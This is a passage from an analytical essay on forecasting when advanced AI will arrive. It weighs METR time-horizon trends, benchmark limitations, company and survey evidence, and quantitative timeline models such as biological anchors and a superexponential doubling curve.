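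The answers range from early 2027 to late 2031. The choice of target contributes somewhat more to this spread than the doubling time does. Switching from the lowest target to the highest multiplies the wait by 2.8, while switching from the fast doubling time to the slow one multiplies it by 2.2. Testing more models would help to settle the doubling time, but it would not show what task length AI must reach to do most economically valuable work.

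The starting point is uncertain too. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the number of doublings in every row rises by 1.3, and if it was 66 hours, the number falls by 2.5. Those two cases differ by 11 months at the fast rate and two years at the slow one. Both doubling times also predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. That means slower growth, so the corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer.

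In November, METR updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Astra's horizon is well above the 24 hours that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives as a median guess for the end of 2026. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, a horizon that doubles at this rate would reach 167 hours around April 2027, 2,000 around May 2028 and 20,000 around May 2029. The lowest and highest targets are still two years apart.

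A doubling time also depends on the tasks and models used to estimate it. When METR replaced its first suite with a larger one in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though few of the models had changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend between them steeper. The list of models may also be incomplete, since METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases for lack of staff time.

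These calculations all assume a constant rate, but there is some evidence that the rate has changed. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 to help from AI. If the rule of five points per doubling holds, a 1.9-fold increase would shorten a doubling time of 196 days to 103. If AI's help kept growing, the doubling time would keep shrinking, as some forecasting models assume.

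Outsiders can't fully check this finding because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The finding also depends on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this reading out. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* replies that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. It cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A forecaster could reasonably give some weight to a faster trend without treating it as established for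 the whole industry.

### From test scores to useful work

AI can turn out to be less useful than a benchmark trend seems to imply, even if the scores are accurate and the trend continues. One reason is that developers may improve a score without improving the ability behind it. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons. A high score is better evidence of the underlying skill when no developer is training for the test. Suppose that, without such training, 90 percent of models that have the skill get a high score, and 30 percent of those that lack it do. The likelihood ratio is 3, as in the week-long software project example, so a high score again raises a 30 percent prior to 56 percent. If developers then train for the test, and 95 percent of models with the skill and 76 percent of those without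 it get a high score, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the posterior is only 35 percent.

Training can favour benchmark-like tasks even if no developer aims at a particular benchmark. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and learns from its successes. Developers have used this method to make large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to apply when success is slow to appear or difficult to define, as in choosing a research direction. METR needed tasks that a program could mark, so its original suite consists of the kind of tasks for which this training works best.

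METR's tasks differ from most jobs in other ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents to work with or compete against, few of them limit the resources the model can use, and very few punish mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

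Kwa and colleagues tested whether messier tasks show a different trend. They rated their longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If this holds for real work, messiness delays when AI reaches a given level but doesn't stop the trend. However, all these tasks came from METR's suite, so even the messier half was tidier than many jobs.

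The level also depends on which people METR compares AI with. When Kwa and colleagues used real changes to METR's own software as test tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours. Employers mostly want to know how AI compares with people who already know the job.

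Figures from inside AI companies now provide a more direct check. In *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on its own research, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks needing four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

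*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate AI's abilities. It estimates the 80 percent horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap probably comes from familiarity, if the companies measured their tasks by how long their own experienced staff would take. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and dividing the gap by that range still leaves a factor of about 2 to 8, which the messiness of real work might explain.

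The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. If it stays at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmark by 1.2 years at 89 days per doubling and by 2.7 years at 196 days. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

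OpenAI's other figures support the trend better. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35 percent) than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23 percent). At that level of reliability, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if success has come to depend less on task length. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, and in October it cut them by a little over a third. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, the 80 percent horizon in October was about one-eighth as long as the 50 percent horizon. Agents can thus get much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones to work unsupervised. The 80 percent horizon is therefore more useful for forecasting reliable automation, and the 50 percent horizon for forecasting what AI can sometimes achieve.

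METR has also begun testing work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does see progress at designing evaluations, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" when models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But two ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

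A task can be easy to score and still be open-ended. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 per percentage point. It calls the budget at which AI and human work produce equal gains the expenditure horizon, above which human work was the better value, and estimated it at anywhere from $0 to $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain because it rests mainly on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. Still, the test shows how well AI can keep improving something after the easy gains have been made, which a pass-or-fail task cannot show.

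### Whether several trends are better than one

Many of these weaknesses are specific to one benchmark, so forecasters often check whether several agree. Kwa and colleagues repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified and again found exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning problems, found that a single exponential curve fitted models from June 2023 to February 2026 very well. The ECI, which combines many tests, has also risen steadily. Errors in METR's human completion times could not produce growth on benchmarks that do not use those times.

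This agreement is good evidence that AI models have improved quickly at tasks a program can mark. It is weaker evidence for the exact rate, since 70 and 143 days are far apart, and the WeirdML analysis relies on language models to estimate how long people would take. Some of the agreement also arises because the estimates share data. For example, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to METR's later figure of a working week, but converting index points into hours requires the horizons METR had already measured.

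Agreement among past trends is even weaker evidence that growth will continue, because the trends may share a cause. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that each year computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these multiply to about 11-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which they round down to 10. If effective compute drives the scores on every benchmark, ten rising benchmarks are closer to one piece of evidence about future growth than to ten.

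If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing as before, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. If each doubling of the time horizon requires the same multiple of effective compute, the doubling time would lengthen by a factor of 1.6, from 89 days to 143 or from 196 to 315. Progress on SWE-bench, WeirdML and the ECI would probably slow at the same time, and their earlier agreement would not have indicated that a slowdown was coming. The relationship between compute and ability could also change. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws, formulas relating compute to performance, have predicted well over limited ranges but that simple versions sometimes break down.

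METR found that Anthropic's scores appear to have accelerated without any acceleration in training compute, which is some evidence against a single cause. But help from AI could itself become a shared cause, raising scores fastest on the checkable tasks that developers can most easily train for. Tests that require different things of a model would add more evidence than another coding benchmark marked automatically in the same way. The expenditure horizon, METR's judgement tasks and OpenAI's internal success rates are three such tests, although each has only a short record from which to estimate a trend.

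## Evidence from developers, investors and surveyed experts

Outsiders know OpenAI's internal success rates only because OpenAI chose to report them. A forecaster using a report as evidence needs to ask how likely the source was to make it if its claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI systems now do most of the research at some company, and the company then announces that they do. She thinks it would announce this with probability 0.9 if it were true. She puts the probability at 0.6 even if it were false, because staff might sincerely overrate their tools and the company would gain from a reputation for fast progress. The announcement's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises her odds from 3/7 to 4.5/7 and her probability to only 39 percent. A result with a likelihood ratio of 6 from an independent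 test would have raised it to 72 percent.

A forecast gains little support when several people at the same company repeat it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that in March 2025 Anthropic told the White House to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark have made the same prediction, but these are hardly three separate forecasts, since the company was citing an essay by Amodei. A company that names a date risks embarrassment if it is wrong, which is some reason to think it believes its forecast, though not that the forecast is accurate.

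### Interest and selection

A company can benefit from understating its AI's abilities as well as from exaggerating them. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and any doubt about this would have obliged the company to write more comprehensive risk reports.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several ways in which Anthropic's main evidence, a survey of 16 employees, leaned towards the reassuring answer. One table described the capabilities it covered as ones "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The lowest available answer on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within that time was a chance below 50 percent, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40 percent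 would all have seemed to rule it out. Anthropic also followed up with the five employees who had given higher answers, but this would not have caught anyone else who had misread the question and answered too low. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

A source can also mislead by choosing which true findings to publish. For example, a company might have five independent measures of how much AI speeds up its research, each with a 60 percent chance of looking impressive if the speed-up is large and a 20 percent chance if it is small. An impressive result on a measure chosen in advance has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the company instead publishes whichever measure looks best, it will have an impressive result 99 percent of the time when the speed-up is large and 67 percent of the time when it is small. The ratio falls to about 1.5, even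 though the published figure is accurate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* bases part of its case for faster development on previously unreported internal data, and outsiders cannot tell what other measures Anthropic looked at.

### AI's share of research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Publishing the same measure regularly leaves less room for selective reporting, and Anthropic plans to do this with an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude leads a task (AL4) when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning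 that AI did at least large parts of it under close direction, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used Claude to assess how much Claude contributes to the company's AI research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

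A rater biased towards Claude would inflate the 26 percent. But if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the February figure limits how much indiscriminate bias there can be, because a rater that wrongly put 5 percent of tasks at AL4 would have reported about 5 percent in February too. The rater could still be too generous in borderline cases, which may have been much more common by August. The rise may also look more abrupt than the underlying improvement, because the index counts only tasks that have reached AL4. If a quarter of the tasks were just below AL4 in spring, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 by August.

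AI's share of the tasks does not show how fast research is going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence of that, and it found a 1.9-fold rise in the growth of Anthropic's benchmark index. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower, at least 1.5-fold in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-fold estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that the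 pace would have risen about 1.2-fold without AI's help, instead of 2-fold.

METR is a better source than Anthropic here because it does not sell the models. It also had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely to have read one into the data. But METR warns that the index measures easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement. It also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The pace may also be less unusual across the industry. Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models.

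OpenAI's data can be read more sceptically. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company had set and defined the goal itself, and it used its own measurements to judge that it had met it. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam looked instead at how often OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help. They did so 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He puts their 80 percent time horizon at about 15 minutes, close to the 16 minutes estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and finds that July's results were no better than those for January to July as a whole.

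OpenAI's claim and Naam's reading can both be right. An intern may work under direction, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Naam wants to know whether AI could run a long research project alone. If each step succeeds 86 percent of the time and nobody corrects the failures, ten steps in a row will succeed only 22 percent of the time. OpenAI had an incentive to present its agents well, so figures that show their limits deserve more trust than its announcement that it had reached its goal.

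Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. METR's later finding is evidence against this, but much weaker evidence against his point about autonomy. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. AI could therefore double the pace of research without being able to do it alone.

### Silence as evidence

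The absence of reports can also be evidence. METR relied on such evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. The probability of such a report by then might be 0.8 if the model could do this and 0.02 if it could not. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a report would then be 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2, which would lower a 10 percent prior that the model has this capability to about 2 percent.

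Silence about training compute is usually weaker evidence. A forecaster might think there is a 30 percent chance that a developer trained its new model with ten times as much computing power as before, and then find that the developer has not disclosed the amount. The developer might hide such an increase from rivals, but it might also hide the lack of one. If the probability of silence is 0.9 with a tenfold increase and 0.8 without it, her estimate rises only to 33 percent. She would learn more from the silence of a developer that normally publishes the figure. If that developer stays silent only 10 percent of the time after an ordinary increase but 70 percent of the time after a tenfold one, silence is seven times as likely after a tenfold increase, and her estimate rises to 75 percent.

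Companies may also withhold figures on how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues mention concerns about competition, regulators and reputation. A company might fear that a high figure would help its rivals or alarm a regulator, or that a low one would make it look as if it had fallen behind. Unless a forecaster has reason to think one of these motives is much stronger than the other, she should not infer from a company's silence that the figure is high or low.

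Missing results can also distort the figures that companies publish. OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at 86 percent of short tasks, but it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were a fifth of the short tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 69 percent, if all of them failed, to 89 percent, if all of them succeeded. Outcomes are perhaps uncertain more often when an agent has failed, which would put the true rate below 86 percent.

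Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report are harder to interpret, because METR did see the evidence. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the material was commercially sensitive and that explaining what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. These reasons make most sense if Anthropic has found something worth copying, so the redactions are slight evidence of a real speed-up. But companies also keep ordinary research methods secret, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

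A reader therefore has to rely on METR's judgement about material she cannot see. noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that deciding how much of it to believe takes a lot of guesswork. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. For the earlier review of the risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether but did not. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so readers could have noticed if it never appeared.

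### Developers' beliefs and measured speed

METR has also compared people's beliefs about how AI affects their work with measured completion times. From February to June 2025, it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them roughly 20 percent faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. They knew the work well and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

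In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which had begun in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the original developers' task times by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase, so neither result rules out zero effect.

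METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part, a problem METR may have worsened by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This could bias the estimate substantially. For example, if AI saved 5 percent of the time on the tasks developers submitted and 50 percent on the tasks they held back, and they held back a third of their work, the trial would measure a 5 percent saving when the true average was 20 percent. The data show some sign of this effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 percent speed-up overall but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

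Because of the follow-up, the 19 percent slowdown is no longer good evidence about current tools. METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up, but it has no reliable figure for how much. The earlier finding about developers' beliefs remains the best reason to doubt what people report about their own productivity.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Both could be true, since AI makes it quick to build things that would not have been worth building before, such as an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was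 able to inspect the work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered informal Slack polls with little thought, and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The same staff had reported a gain about half as large from an earlier model a few months before. The doubling would still be informative if they exaggerated by the same factor both times, but nobody has shown that they did.

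Researchers can estimate productivity from records of work instead of asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change in OpenAI's public Codex repository without AI. By these estimates, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

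### How wording changes survey answers

Thousands of researchers answered the AI Impacts surveys, which Grace and colleagues ran. Most of them have less to gain from any particular answer than a company does, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

The median forecasts in the 2023 survey were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and 2116 for full automation of labor, which covers every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two dates is therefore inconsistent, and the newest round of the survey has the same problem.

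Rewording a question about the same event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. For example, researchers can ask for the year by which the event has a 50 percent chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. The two answers would agree if respondents already had a timeline in mind, but many probably don't and work out an answer on the spot, starting from whatever the question brings to mind. They might think of benchmarks when asked about tasks, and of surgeons and plumbers when asked about occupations.

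Surveying more people reduces sampling error, but not an error that the wording causes in everyone's answer. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 40 years, the average of 2,500 answers will have a sampling error of less than a year. A forecaster could reasonably read 2047 as anywhere from the early 2030s to the early 2060s, even before considering how accurate expert panels are.

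Changes between survey rounds are more informative, provided the wording stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for machines that can do every task and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor. This is fairly good evidence that AI researchers came to expect both sooner, although a change in who replied could also have contributed.

People who reply to a survey may differ from those who do not. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed for its productivity survey responded. If half of all researchers expected AGI before 2040, and that half were twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey on AGI timelines, two thirds of the replies would give a date before 2040.

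### Investment and revenue

Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the more informative inputs to a forecast because investors, unlike survey respondents, risk money on their beliefs. But an investor can risk a lot of money on something she thinks is unlikely. For example, if AGI would bring a company $1 trillion, spending $100 billion to be ready for it is worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent.

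Fear of rivals lowers the threshold further. If the company would also lose $1 trillion of its existing business by not investing before AGI arrived, investing would make a difference of $2 trillion. The spending would then be worthwhile if the probability of AGI were above 5 percent. Every company in the industry could reason this way and spend heavily even if it thought AGI was unlikely. In a statement that Clark reproduces, employees of AI companies write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. The statement concerns the pace of AI development, but similar pressure could drive spending on data centres.

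Some of the spending would make sense even without AGI, because customers already pay for AI. Large investments are therefore good evidence that managers expect useful products and take AGI seriously, but weak evidence that they expect AGI by any particular date.

Revenue shows what customers think AI is worth to them now. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies (he excludes Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

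Todd explains this apparent acceleration by noting that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so total growth rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 80 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 20 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though neither company is growing any faster.

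## Forecasting models built on uncertain assumptions

Todd made sense of the combined revenue figure by splitting it between companies growing at different rates. Similarly, people who build quantitative timeline models split the question of when AGI might arrive into parts, put a probability distribution on each part, and use a computer to combine the distributions.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will automate coding once time horizons have doubled another 5, 10 or 15 times, and that each doubling will take 3, 6 or 12 months. She considers the three values equally likely in each case. The nine combinations give waits of 15, 30, 30, 45, 60, 60, 90, 120 and 180 months, so her median is five years, with a one-in-three chance of seven and a half years or more. Most models have too many inputs for anyone to list the combinations, so a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates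 a date, and repeats this thousands of times. This is called Monte Carlo simulation.

She is unsure whether the number of doublings is 5, 10 or 15. This is parameter uncertainty, and her simulation accounts for it. She could also be wrong to assume that every doubling takes equally long, which is structural uncertainty. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, ten doublings starting at six months would take 39 months instead of 60. Every run of her simulation uses the same formula, so a million more runs would not reveal a mistake in it. To account for structural uncertainty, she would need to write a second formula and decide how much weight to give each.

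### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built the best-known timeline model of the early 2020s. She asked when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

Nobody knew how much a transformative model would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to estimate the computation that would produce something similar. Epoch AI sets out her answers, the "biological anchors", in a visual guide:

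| Anchor | What it takes as the guide | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
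| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all these figures are much too low. "Horizon" here means roughly how much experience a model needs before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. It differs from METR's time horizon, which concerns the tasks a finished model can do.

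Cotra then projected when developers could afford these amounts of computation. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. The model gave transformative AI an 8 percent chance before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she shared the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that many inputs were uncertain and asked people not to spread its key graphics on social media.

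In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at 15 percent, so she updated as if on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.

Much of this change came from reconsidering the question. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. If human researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times faster would cut this to one year. She also found that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. The continued success of larger models mattered less, because she had already assumed it in her forecast.

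### Inputs that moved the result by decades

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra's model assumed about 3.6-fold growth a year, but Epoch AI's later data put it at 10.7-fold. Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI helps with AI research, used the same 3.6-fold rate and had a median of 2043, about ten years earlier than Cotra's. When John Crox, who wrote a report card on Davidson's model, put in the newer figures, the median moved to 2030.

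A simplified calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ means multiplying by 3 × 10¹¹. At 3.6-fold a year this takes 21 years, until about 2041, and at 10.7-fold it takes 11, until about 2031. (This assumes constant growth, whereas Cotra expected spending to slow.)

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate is 3-fold, and correcting this alone moves the date from 2041 to 2032. Her main source, an image-recognition study that Davidson also used for his prior, implied about 1.7-fold. She lowered the figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on general ability. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for about a third of her error, and her reliance on the study accounts for the rest. Later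 research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

She considered the training horizon her largest source of uncertainty, with good reason. With 3.6-fold growth, moving from the short horizon to the long one shifts the date from 2036 to 2045, about as much as using the wrong growth rate does. But she had spread her weight over low and high anchors, so errors in them partly cancelled out. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. An error in the growth rate, however, moves the date for every anchor in the same direction.

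A sensitivity analysis can find such inputs in advance. The forecaster varies one input at a time within a plausible range and records how much the forecast changes. Cotra did this informally and gave readers tools to do it themselves. But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she had used single values for core variables such as algorithmic efficiency. An input with a single value adds nothing to the spread of a simulation's results, however uncertain that value is. This helps explain why the model assigned less than a 10 percent chance to the dates that now seem most likely.

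Epoch AI's Direct Approach shows how sensitive a model without biological anchors can be. It estimates how much training a language model needs before a human judge cannot tell its scientific writing from a scientist's. In Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, researchers varied two guesses, how much slower human judges are than an ideal judge, and how much text the AI must get past them:

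| Setting | Median for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's settings (judges roughly 7 to 430 times slower, one paper) | 2033 |
| Judges 5 to 100 times slower | 2039 |
| About ten papers' worth of text instead of one | 2057 |
| Judges 2 to 5 times slower | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis considered none of these settings wildly implausible. Changes in the other direction had much less effect because the model assigned no probability to transformative AI having already arrived, so the median could not move much earlier. A sensitivity analysis can therefore make late dates look more open to dispute than early ones. The part of the model based on data was also sensitive. In another version of the model, the median moved from 2054 to 2044 when the researchers corrected the formula relating training to performance.

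### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published a timelines model to support the scenario *AI 2027*. They used it to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do a leading AI company's programming about 30 times as fast as its best staff. The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and calculated when the horizon would reach a chosen threshold. The forecasters gave about a 40 percent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

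If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, the one after that 3.24, and so on. The time for n doublings is

4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … + 4(0.9)ⁿ⁻¹ = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings finish in 40 months:

| Doublings | Months if each takes 10% less time | Months if each takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.1 | 40 |
| 20 | 35.1 | 80 |
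| 30 | 38.3 | 120 |
| 40 | 39.4 | 160 |
| Infinitely many | 40 | Never finishes |

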